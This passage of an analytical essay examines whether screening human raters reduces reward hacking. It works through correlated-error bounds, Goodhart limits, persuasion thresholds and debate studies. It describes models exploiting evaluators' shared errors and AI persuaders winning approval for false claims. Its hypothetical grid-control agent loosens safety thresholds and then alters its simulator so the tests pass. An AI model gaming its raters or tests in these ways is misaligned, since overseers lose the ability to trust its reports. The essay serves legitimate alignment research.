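Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze how much such errors matter when a search picks the highest-scoring output. They study automated judges, but the mathematics is the same for people. Suppose J raters score an output, and each score equals the output's true quality plus an error. Each rater's error has mean zero and variance σ² over the possible outputs. The average correlation between two raters' errors is ρ, which is 0 if they make unrelated mistakes and 1 if they always make the same ones.

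The variance of the pool's mean error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by J². There are J variances, each equal to σ², and J(J − 1) covariances, which average ρσ². So

$$v = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

If the raters' errors are unrelated, v is σ²/J, and the developer can make it as small as they like by adding raters. But when the errors are correlated, v never falls below ρσ², the shared error, however many raters are added.

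The next step is to work out how far a search can exploit it. In best-of-n, the developer keeps whichever of the n candidates has the highest mean score. Let ē be the pool's mean error on a candidate. For any positive number t,

$$e^{\,t\,\mathbb{E}[\max \bar e]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\,t \max \bar e}\right] \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\,t \bar e_k}\right] \;\le\; n\,e^{\,t^2 v/2}$$

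The first inequality holds because the exponential function curves upward (Jensen's inequality). The second holds because the largest of several positive terms can't exceed their sum. The third is an assumption, that very large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives an upper limit of (ln n)/t + tv/2, which is smallest when t = √(2 ln n / v). The result is

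$$\mathbb{E}[\max \bar e] \;\le\; \sqrt{2v \ln n}$$

The error on the chosen output can't exceed the largest error among the candidates, so this also limits how much the pool overrates the chosen output on average. The candidates don't have to be independent, but they must come from a source for which the assumptions about errors hold, and knowing the variance isn't enough to establish the assumption about large errors. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to adaptive searches, provided the assumptions hold at every step. They caution that it does not cover training in which the model and its evaluators keep changing together.

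Harshness plays no part in the result, because marking down every answer to a question by the same amount doesn't change which one wins.

### When a better pool is easier to exploit

The formulas show how a pool of individually better raters can be easier to exploit as a group. In the table, each pool has 20 raters and the search covers 1,000 candidates. All the inputs are invented. The ceiling is the limit on how much the pool overrates the chosen output on average.

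| Pool | σ² | ρ | Shared error, ρσ² | v | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.240 | 1.82 |
| Screened | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.315 | 2.09 |
| Screened, break-even | 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.240 | 1.82 |
| Screened, same shared error as the broad pool | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.220 | 1.74 |

Each rater in the screened pool has 40% less error variance than a rater in the broad pool. But the screened raters have more of their errors in common, so averaging removes less of their error and the ceiling rises from 1.82 to 2.09. The screened pool does better than the broad one only if the correlation between its raters' errors is below about 0.37.

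Hiring more raters would hardly help. With 200 screened raters instead of 20, the ceiling would fall from 2.09 to 2.04. The value of a pool is easier to see in terms of how many independent raters would give the same variance, which is

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

The 20 people in the broad pool are equivalent to about 4.2 independent raters of the same quality, and the 20 in the screened pool to about 1.9. Real automated judges can be just as redundant. Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. The true figure could be higher, because they measured errors against another automated judge, and any noise in that judge's scores looks like an error shared by the whole panel.

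A rise in ρ, the correlation between raters' errors, does not necessarily mean that screening has backfired. In the last row of the table, screening halves the variance of the errors peculiar to each rater and leaves the shared error unchanged. The correlation rises from 0.20 to 0.33 because shared error makes up more of what remains, yet this pool is harder to exploit than the broad one. For a large pool, screening backfires if it raises ρσ², the variance of the shared error.

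Nobody seems to have tested whether screening raters for resistance to persuasion makes their errors more or less correlated. Screening may lower the correlation if many ordinary people fall for flattery, because removing them would reduce that shared error. But it may raise the correlation if people who pass the same test have similar education and habits of thought, and all trust an answer with citations and worked steps. A developer could find out by having a broad pool and a screened pool rate the same outputs, with known answers, and comparing their errors.

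The ceilings may also exaggerate the difference between pools. Suppose that candidate quality and each pool's errors are independent and normally distributed, and that quality has a variance of 1. Choosing the best of 1,000 candidates with perfect judgment would then give an output about 3.24 standard deviations above average. The broad pool would get 2.91 and the screened pool 2.83, so both would capture most of the possible gain.

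This calculation is reassuring partly because it rests on optimistic assumptions. Under them, a longer search always finds better outputs on average, so the model can't reproduce the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured. In practice, evaluators' errors may be larger on unusual outputs than on typical ones. Training can also make misleading outputs more common, which changes the distribution of candidates.

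### Why agreement cannot certify a pool

Developers cannot detect shared error by checking whether raters agree. If twenty raters all give an essay 8 out of 10, the essay may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and contain something that led every rater to overrate it.

Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Let q be the true quality of each output, e a rater's error, and h any quantity that varies between outputs and averages zero. If true quality were q + h instead of q, and every rater's error were e − h instead of e, then every score would stay exactly the same, since

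$$(q+h) + (e-h) = q + e$$

So a developer can't distinguish the two situations with any statistic calculated from the scores, even after collecting more scores from the same pool.

Disagreement does reveal something, namely the errors that raters do not share. If the raters have no personal tendencies to score high or low, the expected spread of their scores around the pool's mean is

$$\sigma^2 (1-\rho)\,\frac{J-1}{J}$$

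This is 0.76 for the broad invented pool and 0.29 for the screened one. The screened raters would appear much more consistent, and a developer might take this as proof that screening had worked, even though their pool is easier to exploit. Selecting raters for agreement could make the problem worse, because when most raters share a mistake, the filter would tend to remove the ones who are right.

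Detecting errors that evaluators share requires evidence from outside the pool of evaluators, such as questions with known answers. A developer who wants a more precise assurance needs more of this evidence. Afrin and Shihab derived a guarantee that uses two separate measures of quality and tested it on school mathematics problems, where a computer can check the answers. With 80 pairs of outputs, the guarantee was too loose to be informative, and they estimate that a useful one would require about 100,000 pairs. Their guarantee allows for the worst case, and a rougher estimate would need less data.

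Open-ended questions are harder still, because a developer has to find a substitute for the right answer. Afrin and Shihab compared the scores of two automated judges that they had kept out of their panels to serve as substitutes. The correlation between the two was 0.42 on the mathematics problems. On open-ended prompts it was −0.21, so outputs that one judge ranked highly tended to rank somewhat lower with the other. A developer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same pool of raters, depending on which judge they used to check it.

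Regularly replacing or retraining evaluators does not remove the need for outside evidence. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends updating evaluators as the model changes, so that they learn to recognize its latest exploits. But it warns that a model and an evaluator that adapt to each other can settle on shortcuts that work for both without external correction.

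### What a very large pool converges to

If shared error doesn't average out, it should determine what training produces once a pool is large enough for the other errors to cancel. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves a version of this for reward models. It assumes that a developer draws n reward models independently from a population, averages their scores, and finds the best model for that average at a fixed divergence penalty λ. As n grows, the expected true quality of the trained model's outputs approaches what training on r̄, the average score over the entire population, would give.

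If the population's errors cancel out, r̄ equals true quality, and a large ensemble is as good as perfect judgment. If the population is biased overall, training against a large ensemble produces whatever that bias favors. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of members halves it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the theorem to explain the shared mistakes that Eisenstein and colleagues observed.

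The penalty determines how much a shared error matters. Training weights each output by $e^{r/\lambda}$, so a shared error that raises an output's average score by 0.1 multiplies that output's frequency by $e^{0.1/\lambda}$ relative to an equally good output that the raters judge correctly. This factor is 2.7 at λ = 0.1 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.01, and adding members to the ensemble does not change it.

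The theorem applies to a screened pool if each rater is like a random draw from the people who would pass the test, and if training uses the average of their scores. A real reward model fitted to pooled comparisons only approximates such an average. Even so, the theorem distinguishes hiring more people who pass the same test, which only brings the pool closer to that group's r̄, from choosing a different test, which can change r̄ and therefore what training favors.

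A larger pool of raters can make a failure more consistent. In the earlier example, 62% of screened raters approved a rigorous-looking wrong answer and 60% approved the correct one. If the developer asked 20 of these raters, and they judged the two answers independently, chance would largely decide which answer won. With 10,000 raters, the wrong answer would win almost every time.

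## Whether a harder pool delays failure or prevents it

A harder pool might let a developer train for longer before quality falls, or prevent the decline entirely. A developer could distinguish the two by keeping the pool fixed, raising the optimization pressure without limit, and measuring where true quality ends up.

Let Q(D) be the average true quality of a model's outputs once training on a pool's approval has moved it a divergence D from its starting point. The pool's limit is

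$$L = \lim_{D\to\infty} Q(D)$$

Screening delays failure if L is the same for the broad and screened pools but quality falls at a higher D with the screened pool. It changes the limit if L differs between the pools, and ideally L is higher for the screened pool.

Best-of-n makes this easy to calculate. Rank all the outputs a model might write for a prompt by the pool's score, and let u be an output's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. If outputs at position u have true quality q(u), the output that best-of-n selects has an average quality of

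$$Q(n) = \int_0^1 q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

Suppose that quality equals u, except for some outputs that have quality 0 but that the pool scores highly. The table gives the result for three invented pools.

| Candidates searched | Broad pool, errors fill the top 5% | Screened pool, errors fill the top 0.1% | Screened pool, errors fill the 90th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
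| 4 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 31 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Reducing the errors from 5% to 0.1% of outputs raises the best achievable quality from 0.62 to 0.94, but it only delays the collapse, and quality still ends at zero. The pool in the last column makes as many errors as the broad pool, but it scores those outputs below the ones it rates highest, so a long search doesn't select them, which changes the quality that the search ends at.

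*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) sorts the possible limits more finely. It models optimization as keeping only the outputs whose proxy score exceeds a rising cutoff. In the worst case, "strong" Goodhart, quality falls to its minimum, while in the "weak" case it stays short of its maximum. In the "benign" case, quality reaches its maximum even though scores and quality become uncorrelated among the remaining outputs. The paper builds on *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), which distinguished useless optimization from harmful optimization.

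Optimization can raise a judge's score without improving performance on the task. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a production system in which a revised prompt raised an automated judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

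### How long it takes to fool a resistant rater

A simple model gives a sense of how much delay screening could buy. Suppose that every bad output has some persuasive push, which follows a standard normal distribution across the bad outputs a model writes. An output fools a rater when its push exceeds the rater's resistance, τ. On average, a search must then go through

$$\frac{1}{1-\Phi(\tau)}$$

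bad outputs to find one that works. If the average rater has a resistance of 2, that is about 44.

The benefit of screening depends on how much resistance varies between people. If it varies as much as push does, the most resistant tenth of raters have an average threshold of 3.755, and fooling a rater at that threshold takes about 11,500 candidates, roughly 260 times as many as for a rater of average resistance. But the 3.9-point questionnaire effect that Jones and colleagues found corresponds to only about 0.11 per standard deviation on this scale. Selecting the top tenth by questionnaire would raise the threshold to 2.2 and the number of candidates to 72.

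The table includes both cases and one in between, assuming, as before, that people's long-run rates of giving in vary by 15 points. It also shows the result for the most resistant of 8 billion people, who would be about 6.4 standard deviations above average if resistance is normally distributed.

| Added resistance per standard deviation | Resistance of a top-tenth rater | Candidates needed | Resistance of the top person in 8 billion | Candidates needed |
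|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 2.2 | 72 | 2.7 | about 300 |
| 0.44 | 2.8 | about 360 | 4.8 | over 1 million |
| 1 | 3.755 | about 11,500 | 8.4 | about 45 quadrillion |

Every number in the table is finite, so a long enough search always finds something that works. Sampling 45 quadrillion answers is impractical, but training can also raise the push of typical outputs. Raising the average by δ while keeping the same spread produces a divergence of δ²/2, so a model could fool the most resistant person with half of its bad outputs at a divergence of about 35 nats. In an answer of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time), that is only 0.035 nats per token.

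These extreme figures depend on the normal distribution holding far beyond the range any test could check. Real persuasive push may have a maximum, and if a rater's resistance exceeds it, no search will find a way to persuade that rater.

Fooling a rater also isn't the same as beating the good answers. Suppose the reward is a plain yes or no. With unlimited pressure, training then produces only approved outputs, in the same proportions as the starting model. If a share g of the starting model's outputs is good, and the rater approves a share h of good outputs and a share ε of bad ones, the final share of good outputs is

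$$\frac{gh}{gh + (1-g)\,\varepsilon}$$

If the starting model answers a hard question correctly once in 1,000 attempts and raters approve 70% of correct answers, training on the average rater ends with about 3% of answers correct. The figure is about 5% with the rater selected by questionnaire and 89% with the top-tenth rater at 3.755. So a harder pool can change the limit, even though a finite search can fool it. But if the model has no correct answer to give, g is 0 and every approved answer is wrong, however resistant the rater, so screening can only delay failure.

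### Screening again after each round

A developer could keep the same pool of raters, or update it after each round of training by testing people against the model's latest outputs and hiring those who still resist. Wahi separates these two situations because adapting to a fixed evaluator is a different problem from adapting to one that changes in response.

The supply of people limits how long this can continue. Suppose resistance varies as much as push does, the most favorable case in the table, and each round of training raises the average push by 1. To keep false approvals at the same rate, each new pool must be one standard deviation more resistant than the last. Finding 100 raters at least three standard deviations above average would require testing about 74,000 people. That number rises to 3.2 million at four standard deviations and about 350 million at five. Only about eight people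 in the world would be six or more standard deviations above average.

That calculation treats resistance as a single number. If a model learns different tricks in each round, different people may be good at noticing them, so the developer could find suitable raters without looking for ever rarer people. But if the developer replaces the old raters with specialists in the latest trick, the pool may become vulnerable to earlier ones. The pool needs raters who resist every trick, or enough specialists in each trick for their objections to outweigh the other raters' approval.

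More capable models could use up the advantage without any training against the pool. If a new model's outputs average 2 on the scale instead of 0, fooling the top-tenth rater takes about 25 candidates instead of 11,500. If the average stays at 0 but the spread doubles, it takes about 33. A developer who measured a pool's resistance with last year's model could therefore greatly overestimate the protection it gives against this year's.

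### Why a flawed proxy need not end in failure

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, under some conditions, a pool with exploitable errors need not eventually fail. Here too, a score is true quality plus an error, and the outcome depends largely on how often extreme errors occur. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if, as x grows, the probability of an error larger than x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns behave like this, while a normal distribution is light-tailed.

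Suppose that quality and error are independent and light-tailed, quality has no upper bound, and the scores have a continuous distribution. Then as the divergence penalty shrinks toward zero, the best solution's average quality rises without limit. More optimization therefore keeps helping, even though the proxy's score is wrong for nearly every output.

By contrast, if scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score, however high, and any divergence, however small, some model reaches that score within that divergence. It can do this by very rarely producing outputs with enormous errors. If an output's error is t, producing it with probability c/t adds about c to the average score, and the divergence this adds shrinks to zero as t grows. When quality is light-tailed, the model's quality can stay almost the same. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although their theorem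 shows only that such models exist, and training may not find them.

Another form of optimization keeps only outputs that score above a cutoff. If error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the kept outputs returns to its starting value as the cutoff rises, because the very high scores come almost entirely from error.

A pool's approval rate can't be heavy-tailed, because it lies between 0% and 100%. The scores of a reward model trained on the pool's choices have no such bounds, so Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The scores looked light-tailed, especially on text written by another language model. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

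If errors are light-tailed, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality were not independent. In their example, a proxy is accurate for very good and very bad outputs but has large, normally distributed errors for mediocre ones. Although the errors average zero at every level of quality, high scores come almost entirely from mediocre outputs, so quality stops improving. They say quality approaches the average, 0, but in their example the limit works out to 1, the top of the mediocre range. A screened pool could have this weakness if skeptics recognize excellent and terrible work but vary widely in how they rate competent-looking work.

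Majka and El-Mhamdi analyze dependence directly. Let a be the variance of quality, b the variance of error and c their covariance. If both follow a joint normal distribution, average quality above a high cutoff m is approximately

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\; m$$

They assume that quality varies more than error, which guarantees that the fraction is positive and quality keeps rising. Without that assumption, the fraction can be negative. For example, if a = 1, b = 4, and the correlation between error and quality is −0.75, so that the pool overrates worse outputs, the fraction is −0.25 and optimization drives quality down without limit. If screening then halves the standard deviation of the errors without changing the correlation, the fraction becomes +0.5 and optimization raises quality instead.

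In another of their examples, making extreme errors rarer speeds up the decline in quality instead of slowing it. Quality follows an exponential distribution, and errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest for the worst outputs. As the cutoff m rises, average quality falls toward zero in proportion to 1/m^(k−1), where a larger k means that extreme errors are rarer. Doubling the cutoff divides average quality by 4 when k = 3 and by 16 when k = 5. A developer therefore can't assume that a pool with fewer large errors will at least fail more slowly.

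### The shapes a quality curve can take

The path to the limit can be misleading too. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies the best-of-n integral behind the first table in this section. It describes four shapes the path can take, depending on whether true quality rises or falls with the proxy score at each end of the scale.

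| Quality at the bottom of the proxy scale | Quality at the top | Effect of searching more candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with score | Rises with score | Steady improvement |
| Rises with score | Falls with score | Improvement, then decline ("reward hacking") |
| Falls with score | Rises with score | Decline, then improvement ("reward grokking") |
| Falls with score | Falls with score | Steady decline |

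A pool of harsh raters could plausibly produce the third shape if its members dislike most plain, correct answers but can recognize excellent ones. A short search would then make the model worse, and a developer might abandon a pool that would have worked well at higher pressure.

Average quality can change direction more than once as the search grows, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it never does, whatever the relationship between score and quality. Their claim holds if quality itself changes direction at most once along the proxy scale. But if quality at position u is u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰/2, for example, average quality rises until the search size n is 3, falls until n is about 54, and then rises again. So a developer who has measured the curve past its peak still can't infer its limit.

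### How much information a safe objective needs

The case for eventual failure is stronger for AI systems that act in the world. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that knows its environment well and maximizes a fixed proxy based only on outcomes. They imagine a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass, and the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

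They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold s. This lies between the value of an agent that acts without knowing anything about its environment or its designer's preferences, which is useless but mostly harmless, and the value of a capable agent that pursues an unrelated goal. Their theorem gives the least information about those preferences that a proxy must contain to stay above s:

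$$I \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\left[\, s\log_2\frac{s}{v} + (1-s)\log_2\frac{1-s}{1-v} \right] \text{ bits}$$

Here v is roughly the value of pursuing an unrelated goal, plus an allowance for how much that value varies. The quantity p is the best chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. It matters because the designer doesn't know in advance which good outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to rank many of them correctly.

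With s = 0.5 and v = 0.01, the expression in brackets is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs 2.3 million bits. Each comparison between two outputs supplies at most one bit, so 90,000 comparisons supply at most 4% of that. Better raters help, but only up to a point. If mistakes are random, a rater who picks the better output 62% of the time provides about 0.04 bits per comparison, and one who is right 90% of the time provides about 0.53. Even a perfect rater would provide only one bit, which is less than twice as much as the 90% rater.

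The theorem relies on strong assumptions. Its basic form assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, so the proxy can't generalize. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of similar outcomes that share a value, and argue that the requirement could remain enormous, because if an agent can't reach one outcome in a group, it probably can't reach the others either. This argument seems reasonable for the grid but less so for ordinary question answering. If the outcome is just the text of an answer, a model can write any answer, p is close to 1, and the requirement falls to a few bits. The result is a much greater concern for an agent trained on raters' approval of what it achieves in the world than for a chatbot trained on their approval of its answers.

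Another assumption is that the proxy stays fixed. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a designer could correct bad behavior as it appears by repeatedly updating the objective, and that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. They leave open when such updating would prevent a catastrophe. Screening raters again after each round is a crude way to update the objective.

The policy that training converges to can also be bad without being catastrophic. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) measure harm against two reference points: the value of the world if nobody deploys the agent, and the value of a simple course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences, which would undo most of what people have built. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves the world worse than the first reference point but far better than the second.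 A chatbot whose answers have become persuasive but useless might likewise do only limited harm, unless people rely on those answers for important decisions.

### How much pressure a smaller pool can support

Screening can also reduce the pressure that training can usefully apply, because a smaller pool may supply fewer comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how much improvement M comparisons can support. In their model, the quality of possible responses is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The gain in average quality over the starting model is then at most

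$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Beyond a certain divergence, the comparisons don't contain enough information to improve the model. Aouad and colleagues recommend setting the divergence D near ln(pM). The bound shows that quality can't keep growing past that point, not that it falls, but further optimization pressure adds risk without improving quality.

They tested the predicted dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, then used best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 candidates each. The best achievable quality closely followed the square root of ln M, even when a third of the labels differed from the true ranking. A plain logarithm fitted the results for the smallest reward model about equally well. They have not yet tested the law with human preferences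 or by training a language model.

If a screened pool is one-tenth the size of the broad one and each rater does the same amount of work, the number of comparisons, M, falls by a factor of ten and the recommended divergence falls by ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Going from 90,000 comparisons to 9,000 lowers the upper limit on the quality gain by only about 10% if every response is relevant to every prompt, and by about 17% if 1% are.

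Having fewer comparisons can still cancel out much of the delay. In the threshold model, fooling the average rater through best-of-n search requires a divergence of about 2.8 nats, while fooling the top-tenth rater, whose threshold is 3.755, requires about 8.4. But with 9,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the recommended divergence is 4.5 nats. The developer would run out of useful information long before reaching the pressure at which the screened raters' resistance fails. Asking each screened rater for ten times as many comparisons would restore the recommended divergence to 6.8 nats, if fatigue doesn't make their judgments worse.

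### What delay is worth

Defenders of screening can reply that failure under infinite pressure doesn't matter, because developers never train with infinite pressure. A model only has to be good at the pressure its developer actually uses. In the experiment, hardened reward models allowed three times as many training steps before reward hacking set in, which was a real benefit even though failure presumably remained possible. Marklund and colleagues support this view with a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Even when the proxy contains very little information about the designer's preferences, training on some proxy with some limited amount of pressure will produce an agent that does better than one that has no information, provided that some of the agent's default behaviors are better than others.

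To benefit from delay, however, a developer has to know when to stop. Khalaf and colleagues provide a method for best-of-n, which finds the n that satisfies

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

For the first two pools in the opening table, this gives about 4 and 31 candidates. In one of their experiments, the proxy was wrong only about the 5% of outputs it scored highest. Once the search reached about 50 candidates, tuning how strongly selection followed the score gave about 10% more true quality than always taking the top-scoring candidate. But this tuning requires a sample of outputs whose true quality is known.

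The counterargument is that apparent success encourages developers to apply more pressure. A developer who searched 31 candidates with the screened pool in that table would get excellent results and might reasonably try 1,000. Approval would keep rising while quality fell from 0.94 to 0.37, below the 0.62 that the broad pool gave with four candidates. The screened pool in this example is better at any fixed pressure, but it leads to a worse model if the developer responds to its early success by applying too much pressure.

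Pressure may also increase as computing gets cheaper. If a developer's budget bought ten times as many candidates each year, a 260-fold delay would last about two years and five months. The questionnaire's delay, a factor of about 1.6, would last less than three months.

The weight this reply deserves depends more on whether the developer has reliable test items than on the mathematics. A developer that has them can use the results to decide how hard to train against the raters, and so keep most of the benefit of screening. Without them, the developer would see much the same thing before and after the peak, with careful raters approving of the model more and more.

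## Conditions under which choosing raters would change the limit

The argument against screening depends most on its fourth premise, that some bad outputs win the pool's approval as fully as good ones, or more easily. The premise would be false if correct answers always won approval more easily, or if training could never reach a bad output that the pool approves. A developer could also limit the damage by showing that the pool rarely errs on what the trained model writes, or by not using the skeptics' approval in training.

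### Being right stays cheaper than seeming right

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained how education could help employers identify productive workers even if it taught the workers nothing. In his example, a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less productive one is worth 1, but employers can't tell them apart. Each unit of education costs the productive worker 0.5 and the less productive worker 1. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. The productive worker gets the education because he spends 0.75 to earn an extra 1. The less productive worker doesn't, because he would have to spend 1.5. If a unit cost both workers the same, no requirement could separate them.

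Citations and worked steps can help a rater recognize good answers, but only while they are harder to fake than to produce honestly. If faking them is just as easy, a stubborn rater gains nothing by demanding more of them, just as an employer gains nothing by raising an education requirement that weak applicants can meet as easily as strong ones.

For a trained model, the relevant cost is divergence. Making a model write only outputs from some set S takes at least −ln π₀(S) nats, where π₀(S) is how often the starting model writes them. Let G(a) be the good outputs that at least a share a of the pool approves, and B(a) the bad ones. Being right is cheaper if

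$$\pi_0(G(a)) > \pi_0(B(a))$$

for every level of approval that training can reach. Suppose the starting model writes a correct answer with 60% approval once in 100 attempts and an equally popular wrong answer once in 1,000. The correct answers then cost 4.6 nats and the wrong ones 6.9. If a newer model writes the popular wrong answers once in 50 attempts, their cost falls to 3.9 nats and the advantage passes to them.

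Nobody has measured these quantities for a pool of raters, but Jones and colleagues measured a related one, the truth advantage, by comparing how often persuaders succeeded with true and false answers among participants who had initially disagreed. The rows for 50% and 90% confidence are estimates from a statistical model.

| Persuader and setting | Arguing for a true answer | Arguing for a false answer | Truth advantage |
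|---|---|---|---|
| AI, all four experiments | 81% | 71% | 10 points |
| AI, participant 50% confident | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| AI, participant 90% confident | 77% | 60% | 17 points |
| AI, fourth experiment | 78% | 63% | 15 points |
| Human, fourth experiment | 65% | 33% | 32 points |

The advantage at high confidence comes mostly from people who were confident and right. As confidence rose from 50% to 90%, persuaders' success fell by 22 points among people who were right, but by only 6 among people who were wrong. So the advantage seems to depend on knowing something about the question, which a general test of resistance doesn't measure. Such a test can even select against that knowledge. In the earlier example, the gap between approval of good and bad outputs was 60 points for rater A but only 10 for rater B, whom the test selected.

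Some false positions are also hard to defend. The AI persuaders gave up their assigned position in 8% of conversations when it was false, and in only one of 1,467 when it was true. Nearly half of these concessions came from one question, which asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half its tenth-day size. The false answer was day 5 instead of day 9. But this difficulty may be disappearing. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, while GPT-4.5 conceded in 4.6% of its conversations for false answers on the same set of questions.

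### Whether the advantage survives better persuaders

The fourth experiment provides weak evidence that stronger persuaders have a smaller truth advantage. The AI's advantage was 15 points, about half that of the human persuaders, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06), and the difference between the two advantages could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

An older experiment suggests that the effect of skill depends on whether anyone argues back. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave language models science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. In debate, two models defended different answers to a question about a story. In consultancy, a single model defended an assigned answer, right or wrong, and answered the judge's questions. The researchers made the models more persuasive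 using best-of-n, with a model standing in for the judge.

In debate, this optimization increased the truth advantage and made the judges more accurate. In consultancy, it helped models arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for correct ones, and accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers, so they had more room to improve at defending wrong ones. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy.

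The researchers also screened these judges, keeping 21 of 30 based on how often they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. But the same kind of judges did worse with a single adviser than with a debate, so having an opponent mattered even after selection. Debaters could also support their claims with quotations that software had checked against the story. Without such quotations, Khan and colleagues point out, a debater could invent a different plot.

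Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, measured the truth advantage as an incentive. If a judge gives the true answer probability $p_T$ after hearing a case for it, and gives the false answer probability $p_F$ after hearing a case for that one instead, a model's incentive to tell the truth is

$$\ln p_T - \ln p_F$$

With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, this is about 0.29. On 100 school mathematics questions, debate gave the strongest incentive. A single one-sided argument, the stand-in for RLHF, gave no more incentive than rewarding the model for matching what the judge already believed. The incentive grew with the persuader's skill, both in debate and with the one-sided argument, but not when the judge could question a lone adviser. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, so the result may not hold for people, and school mathematics is unusually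 easy to check.

An AI arguing alone about conspiracy theories was not clearly more persuasive when it argued for the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. Fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when a version of the model with its safeguards removed argued for the theory, and fell by 12.1 points when that version argued against it. The standard version produced similar changes.

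The participants' ratings matter even more for RLHF, because a developer who trained on them would have rewarded the misleading side. Participants scored the arguments for conspiracy theories at 4.11 out of 5 and the arguments against them at 3.84. Part of the gap probably arose because they had chosen theories they found somewhat credible. The accurate side did produce more large shifts, with 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moving by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

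Costello and colleagues then told the standard model to use only accurate arguments. The case for conspiracy theories now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while the case against them still lowered it by 11.0. The researchers gave the truth this advantage by restricting the persuader, and they recruited listeners in the same way as before. Even with the restriction, a model using mostly true claims could make people somewhat more likely to believe something false.

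Persuading someone is also a different task from writing the argument they rate higher. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, a 2025 study of debates on subjective questions, found that models were more persuasive when defending positions they already favored. But when judges compared arguments in pairs, they tended to give higher quality ratings to those for positions the models didn't favor. Standard RLHF relies on pairwise comparisons, so even if true claims are more persuasive in conversation, raters may not favor them when labeling.

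An opponent therefore looks like a more promising source of truth advantage than a pool of resistant raters, but debate has weaknesses too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length or fallacies. This moved verdicts 8.6 points toward that side, whether or not it was right. Speaking order had a larger effect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

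Participants who identified the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This gives some reason to select raters who can recognize manipulation. But only about 30% of participants identified the manipulative side, and they answered that question after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a side manipulative because they had already rejected it.

### No false approval within reach

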